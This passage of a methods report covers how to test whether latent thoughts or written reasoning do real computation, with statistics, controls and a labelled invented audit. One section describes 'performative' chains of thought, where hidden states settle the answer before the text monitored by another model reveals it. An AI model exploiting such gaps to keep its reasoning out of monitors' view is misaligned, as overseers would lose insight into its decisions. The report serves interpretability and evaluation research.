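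Later replies examine which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve during RL. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, although losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain. This is evidence against a strict ceiling at the base model's ability. But, as in the rescue test, some of the failures may be bad luck. A base model with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so the right control is a second batch of 256 attempts from the untouched base model.

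The losses may occur because training seldom samples a correct solution to some problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that they fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Yue and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem during training. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, so training usually has no correct solution to reinforce. It can then settle on a wrong approach before a correct one turns up.

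This work suggests that RL mostly shifts probability among solutions the base model could already write, though it also adds some new ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer RL training would change that. Writing one good solution in 256 attempts is a weak kind of ability, because someone needs the answer key to find it, whereas a trained model may produce it on the first attempt. A tester should also take a majority vote over the base model's answers, with the same compute as the trained model, to measure what the base model could do in practice.

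### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

A model can gain operations from training and still write steps that its answer doesn't depend on. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its hidden states already indicate a confident answer. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

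| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | Hidden states up to that point |
| Forced answer | The model itself, made to answer at once |
| Text monitor | The written text alone, read by Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most and combines their states. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance. The monitor could decline to predict if the text did not yet indicate a definite answer, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

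On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast as the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improve over the chain:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
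|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means that the text and the hidden states gain information about the answer at the same rate. The value differs very sharply between easier and harder questions for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, it only halves on the harder questions, so the text still lags behind the hidden states there. The measure compares slopes, so it would also be zero if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. A tester should also report the size of the gap.

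A question's difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the same MMLU questions became readable later in the reasoning. An answer forced before any reasoning comes from a fast pass, so the MMLU result largely means that a big model can recall these facts without writing anything.

The rest of the chain can still correct an answer that appears early in the hidden states. On a question about Python 3, for example, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%, so stopping at that threshold would have kept the mistake. At step 38, the chain reached the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer.

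Such turning points, where the model backtracks or reconsiders, occurred in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the turning points reflect real uncertainty. But they found that neither the turning points in the text nor the shifts in the probe consistently came first. Harder questions could produce more of both without either causing the other.

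They also tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 early and using the probe's answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. Much of the later text therefore seems unnecessary even on hard questions, although the model may need the earlier text to reach its answer.

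### The case that reasoning is mainly latent

Wang uses evidence of this kind to argue that researchers should by default study reasoning in hidden states rather than in written text. Wang compares three explanations for why extra thinking helps: the hidden states carry the reasoning, the written text carries it, or any additional serial computation would be enough.

Written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, which makes it weaker evidence of how the model reached that answer. Signs of the answer can appear in hidden states before the text reaches it, and researchers have improved reasoning by steering a few internal features without asking for written steps. More compute alone does not explain why those particular features matter. Wang treats probes as suggestive and gives more weight to interventions, though many of the interventions cited did not use equal compute in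 the conditions they compared.

To separate the explanations, Wang proposes six experimental conditions. For the sum (9 + 8) × 2, they could look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The model writes 17 and answers 34 |
| Edit to the text | Change the written 17 to 15 |
| Matched text control | Reword the step at equal length and keep the 17 |
| Edit to the hidden state | Keep the written 17 but patch the internal value to 15 |
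| Sham edit to the hidden state | Make an unrelated change of the same size |
| Extra compute only | Allow more steps or samples, with no targeted edit |

If the text carries the calculation, editing the text should change the answer to 30. If the hidden state carries it, the internal patch should change the answer to 30 even though the text still contains 17. If the benefit comes from compute, the last condition should recover most of the gain. The result of the text edit is harder to interpret, because the model turns the new 15 into hidden states as soon as it processes it. An answer of 30 shows that the written value matters, but the model may still do the rest of the calculation in its hidden states.

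In Wang's own experiments, hidden-state methods did best on GSM8K, extra compute did best on harder mathematics, and written methods led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The interventions on GSM8K also favoured hidden states. Removing the relevant hidden state lowered the score by 8.6 points more than the strongest sham edit did, and corrupting that state while preserving the text did 4.9 points more damage than the reverse. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage than corrupting the hidden state.

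The HotpotQA result partly reflects the set-up, which made retrieval depend on a written plan. More importantly, the best methods used only 1.25 to 2.25 times the compute of a direct answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, so these experiments provide little evidence about long chains.

### When the model needs the written steps

The strongest argument that written reasoning contributes to the computation comes from tasks with many serial steps. When a calculation needs more serial steps than an ordinary transformer's layers allow, the model can continue it only by writing tokens, which is consistent with the theorems on chain of thought. This limits the view that reasoning happens in the hidden states but doesn't refute it, because the model still computes in its hidden states between tokens and uses the tokens to carry results from one stretch of computation to the next.

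On logic tasks, the models Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested needed much of their written reasoning before their answers settled. Wang accepts that written steps can be essential when a task requires explicit intermediate results, and that the text is most useful to safety monitors when the harmful behaviour itself needs complex reasoning. But Wang points out that most studies supporting the importance of written reasoning changed the amount of computation as well as the content of the text.

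The A₅ word problem allows a more direct test. The tester chooses lists so long that even a fast pass trained on the task fails, and has the reasoning model write the current arrangement after each item. Two interventions then show whether it uses what it wrote:

1. Cut the chain at different points and force an answer. Accuracy should stay near one in 60 until so few items remain that a fast pass can finish the list. If accuracy is high much earlier, the model did not need the missing steps.

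2. Replace one written arrangement with another valid one and let the model continue. If it works from the text, its answer should be the one that follows from the replacement, which the tester can calculate in advance. As a control, the tester rewrites the same arrangement in a different notation of equal length, which should leave the answer unchanged.

If the model returns to the original answer after the replacement, the tester should check the new text before concluding that the written steps did not affect the answer. The model may have detected the change and recomputed the arrangement in writing. Supplying the remaining format and allowing only one arrangement per item prevents most of these corrections.

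## Sample sizes, control cases and the verdict

Most of these tests compare two numbers, such as the accuracies of a component and its baseline, or one system's accuracy before and after a transplant. To reach a verdict, a tester has to know how large a difference chance could produce and how large a real difference the test could have missed.

### Error bars for two published comparisons

If two systems get shares p₁ and p₂ right on separate samples of n problems, the standard error of the difference is

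SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For example, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave GSM8K scores for the jointly trained coprocessor and the soft-embedding baseline without error bars. The intervals below were calculated for this report from those scores, assuming 1,319 test problems and independent samples.

| Base model | Joint training | Soft embeddings | Difference in points | 95% interval |
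|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 38.6% | 38.5% | 0.1 ± 3.7 | −3.6 to 3.8 |
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 26.5% | 5.0 ± 3.5 | 1.5 to 8.5 |

The near-tie on Qwen-3 does not rule out a small advantage, such as three points, for either system. The gap on GPT-2 is unlikely to come from the choice of test problems alone, because a gap that large would appear in about one test in 200 if the systems were equally good.

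### Comparing answers problem by problem

Both systems presumably answered the same problems, and a paired test uses that. Let b be the number of problems that only the first system solves, and c the number that only the second solves. Problems that both solve or both fail cancel out:

difference = (b − c) / n
SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the systems are equally good, b and c should be about equal.

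Aswal and colleagues report these counts for their removal tests. Removing the pause tokens from their GPT-2 pause-as-thought model also lowered its GSM8K accuracy by five points. The model solved 95 problems only with the tokens and 29 only without them. If removing the tokens made no difference, we would expect about 62 of those 124 problems in each group, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so 95 is almost six standard deviations above the expected count. The confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 3.5 to 6.7 points, about half as wide as the formula for independent samples would give.

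Two separately trained systems usually disagree more often than one system does when run with and without its tokens, so pairing would help less with the coprocessor. If the coprocessor and its baseline disagreed on 300 problems, both intervals in the table would shrink to about ±2.6.

Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. If there are no real differences, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Aswal and colleagues therefore adjust their p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Their weakest positive result, a 2.4-point drop when they removed the thoughts from the mixed-curriculum Llama, remained significant after the adjustment raised its p-value from 0.017 to 0.034.

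### Resampling documents and repeating the training

A bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling. The tester draws n problems from the n test problems, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. After the tester has done this thousands of times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

When a result combines several conditions, each draw has to use the same documents in all of them. Dau and colleagues did this for their depth controls, with 200 documents and 5,000 draws. Suppose three documents have losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 after one loop and 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9 after two. The second loop lowers the loss by 0.1 on every document, so any draw that uses the same documents for both conditions gives exactly 0.1. If the tester drew documents separately for each condition, the estimate could range from −1.9 to 2.1.

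The tester should also resample related measurements as whole groups. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each question in six paraphrases and resamples questions, not paraphrases, because answers to the same question tend to agree. The tester should likewise keep together several sampled answers to one problem, or several transplants into it. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such analyses, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be over three times the usual ones.

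None of these intervals includes random variation between training runs, because a bootstrap over documents keeps the weights fixed. For instance, the share of Sona's benefit from depth that Dau and colleagues credited to distinct iterations changed sign between checkpoints. The interval ran from −3.2% to −2.4% in one and from 0.4% to 0.6% in another, so both exclude zero. The checkpoints also differ in their training data, so random variation may not explain the whole difference, but neither interval reflected how much the share could change from one checkpoint to another.

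Coda-Forno and colleagues report ±1.4 points for GSM8K accuracy across different strengths of their penalty on similar latents, which hints at how much results vary between runs. Those runs differ in more than their random seed, and it is unclear what the 1.4 measures. If it were the standard deviation between repeated runs, and the baseline varied as much, the GPT-2 result would become 5.0 ± 5.2 and would no longer exclude zero. Training each system five times would narrow that to about ±3.9, even without pairing, but a larger test set would not remove the variation between training runs.

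### When a tie is a finding

"No significant difference" means only that the test could not rule out a difference of zero, and a small enough test almost never can. To claim that two systems perform equally well, the tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets its margin at 0.3 points on a rating scale and counts two systems as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within ±0.3. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a loss larger than the margin and the other a gain larger than the margin.

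For a deliberation component, the margin could be the smallest gain that would justify adding it. The 90% interval for the Qwen-3 comparison runs from −3.0 to 3.2. This result is inconclusive with a margin of two points but would establish equivalence with a margin of four, so the tester has to choose the margin before seeing the scores.

Showing that two systems are equivalent takes a lot of data. If both truly solve about 38% of problems, a tester who wants an 80% chance of confirming that their accuracies are within two points of each other needs about 10,000 problems with independent samples. With paired answers, the tester needs about 3,200 problems if the systems disagree on 15% of them. Both numbers exceed the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set.

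CODI's result on the graph task is much stronger evidence of a tie. Of 500 problems, Aswal and colleagues found three that the GPT-2 model solved only with its thoughts and four that it solved only without them. The interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −1.2 to 0.8 points, so the result counts as a tie under a two-point margin.

### Controls that the test itself has to pass

A tie is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Before measuring any model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran a check that takes little compute. It simulated its main statistic once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. The test should raise false alarms at no more than its nominal rate in the first simulation and recover the planted effect in the second.

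Simulation checks the statistics but not the interventions, which need their own controls. The positive control is a component known to take new steps, such as a small looped model trained to follow links around a permutation. The test must detect that the model's later loops matter. Kaplan fine-tunes models on medical advice containing known, increasing shares of harmful answers. A tester could similarly train models that need two, four or eight steps and see how few the test can detect.

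A positive control validates a test only in the settings where the control was run. For example, with reasoning off, one of Kaplan's models behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, but with reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until that share reached 90%.

The negative control is a component that can only repeat. For example, a tester could train a version whose latent thoughts all read the prompt but not one another, so no thought can build on an earlier one. The test must show that this control's later thoughts can be replaced without lowering its score. The control has to score well above chance to begin with, because otherwise no replacement could lower its score. It may need easier problems to reach that level.

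The control model also has to work normally. Dau and colleagues used ordinary transformers as a negative control and ran one layer repeatedly in place of the later ones. Halfway through Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the repetition raised perplexity from about 13,000 to 3.7 million. Results from a model that badly broken provide little evidence of how the test would score harmless repetition.

The pass threshold also needs to be on record. In their check on three models of known calibration, Dau and colleagues set a threshold of 5% for the share of the depth benefit that comes from poor calibration. The two models that should have exceeded it reached 23.5% and 11.8%, and the third stayed below it at −3.7%. They describe 5% as midway between two earlier readings, −0.6% and 25.6%, but the midpoint is 12.5%, which would have missed the model at 11.8%. Writing the threshold into their scripts beforehand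 was good practice, but a dated public record would let others confirm that they did so. A quarter of the way through training, the model that later reached 23.5% was still at −0.9%, so a sound test can appear unable to detect the effect if the positive control is undertrained.

### From the measurements to a verdict

Each of the four claims about the component gets one of three readings. "No" means that the 90% interval lies within the margin, even if it excludes zero. "Yes" means that the 95% interval excludes zero in the predicted direction and the result is not a "no". Anything else is "unclear". For the edit that tests a named procedure, the tester sets a minimum success rate instead of a margin. A "yes" for this edit also requires that the fast pass does not already store and use the same value.

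| Answers depend on the component | Beats the matched baseline | Later steps matter | Predicted edit works | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | – | It adds nothing useful on this task |
| No | Yes | – | – | Its training helped, but the finished system does not need it |
| Yes | No | No | No | The system relies on it, but the same resources do as well without it |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | It adds one useful step or more room to compute, then repeats |
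| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Its successive steps do useful work, by an unknown procedure |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | It runs the named procedure, but the baseline scores as well without it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It runs the named procedure and improves on the baseline |

If a reading is "unclear", the verdict can neither accept nor reject that claim. If either control fails, its test gives no verdict on the claims it was meant to settle. A "no" in the fourth column rejects only the procedure that the tester named. Each verdict applies to the task and difficulty tested, and the same component can fall in different rows on different tasks.

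### An invented audit

Suppose a team audits a component that gives a 12-layer model six latent thoughts, each feeding the next. The numbers here are made up. The team uses the A₅ word problem, in which the model combines a list of rearrangements. A random guess is right 1.7% of the time. When trained to answer directly, the base model scores 96% on lists of eight items but 2% on lists of 32, so the team tests on lists of 32.

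Before training anything, the team records its plan:

- The margin is three points.
- Each system gets five training runs, and the interventions use the component's median run.
- The proposed procedure is that each thought adds eight more items to a running result, so four thoughts should be enough.
- Editing a thought must produce the predicted answer in at least half of the cases.

The baseline has the same starting weights, data and curriculum as the deliberation model, but six soft embeddings replace the thoughts. It runs fewer sequential passes because the extra passes are part of the mechanism being tested.

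The component's five runs score 39%, 35%, 33%, 27% and 6%, and the baseline's score 5%, 4%, 4%, 4% and 3%. The average difference is 24 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 40. The interval is wide mainly because one run barely learned the task. But the verdict on the second claim is "yes", because every component run scores higher than every baseline run. If the component had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 252, since there are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five.

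The team then tries its interventions on the controls. For the positive control, a small looped model trained on the same task, editing the running result gives the predicted answer in 371 of 400 cases, and cutting the later loops destroys its accuracy. The negative control, whose thoughts cannot read one another, solves 700 of 2,000 problems on lists of 12. Replacing its later thoughts with copies of the first lowers that to 688. The 90% interval for the loss is 0.0 to 1.2 points, within the margin, so both controls pass.

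The component's median run solves 660 of 2,000 problems. The team changes its thoughts in four ways:

| Change | Problems solved | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts from another problem | 90 | 580 | 10 | −28.5 ± 2.0 |
| First thought copied into all six places | 130 | 545 | 15 | −26.5 ± 2.0 |
| Random noise as large as the previous change | 618 | 60 | 18 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
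| Fourth thought copied into the last two places | 652 | 21 | 13 | −0.4 ± 0.6 |

The answers depend on the thoughts, including later ones. Noise had only a small effect, so the copies are unlikely to have harmed the answers merely by being unfamiliar. But the last two thoughts are unnecessary, as the proposed procedure predicts.

For the fourth claim, the team moves the second thought from one solved problem (the donor) into another (the recipient). If that thought holds the result of the first 16 items, the new answer should combine the donor's first 16 items with the recipient's last 16. Of 400 attempts, 92 give this answer, 208 keep the recipient's original answer, 8 give the donor's and 92 give something else. Guessing would produce the predicted answer about seven times, so the thought probably carries part of the running result. But 92 is well below the required 200. The positive control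 passed the same test, so the shortfall is probably not due to the test failing to detect a stored result. The model may be recomputing the original result from the prompt, which is still available to it.

The audit's result therefore matches the fifth row. On these lists, the first four thoughts perform useful computation one after another, by a procedure the team has not identified. An ordinary model with more layers might do as well, but the team did not test one.

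The team also trains both systems on GSM8K, where the one with the component scores 1.2 points higher. The 90% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.8, which extends past the three-point margin, and the 95% interval includes zero. So it remains unclear whether the component is worth adding for word problems, and the result on long lists cannot settle that.

### What others need to check the result

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for each combination of problem, system and training run, giving the answer before and after each intervention. Anyone can then redo the paired tests or apply a different margin. If the file cannot be published, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the differences between systems, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between the systems' scores. Aswal and colleagues give the counts b and c for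 their removal tests. They have also released their code and checkpoints, including intermediate ones, so others can run interventions the team did not try.

A report on a component should also disclose:

- the predictions, margin and thresholds, with the date the team fixed them and any later changes
- every training run, including failures, and how many settings the team tried before choosing the one it reports
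- the training data, parameters, positions, serial passes and compute of each system, including whatever did not match
- the rules for leaving out problems or transplant pairs, and how many each rule removed
- the layer, position and size of each intervention, and the source of any transplanted state
- the results of both controls, even if one failed

It is easy to leave out of a report how many settings were tried, though this number can matter as much as the sample size. If a team tries ten equally good settings on GSM8K and their errors are independent, the best will score about two points above the average by chance.
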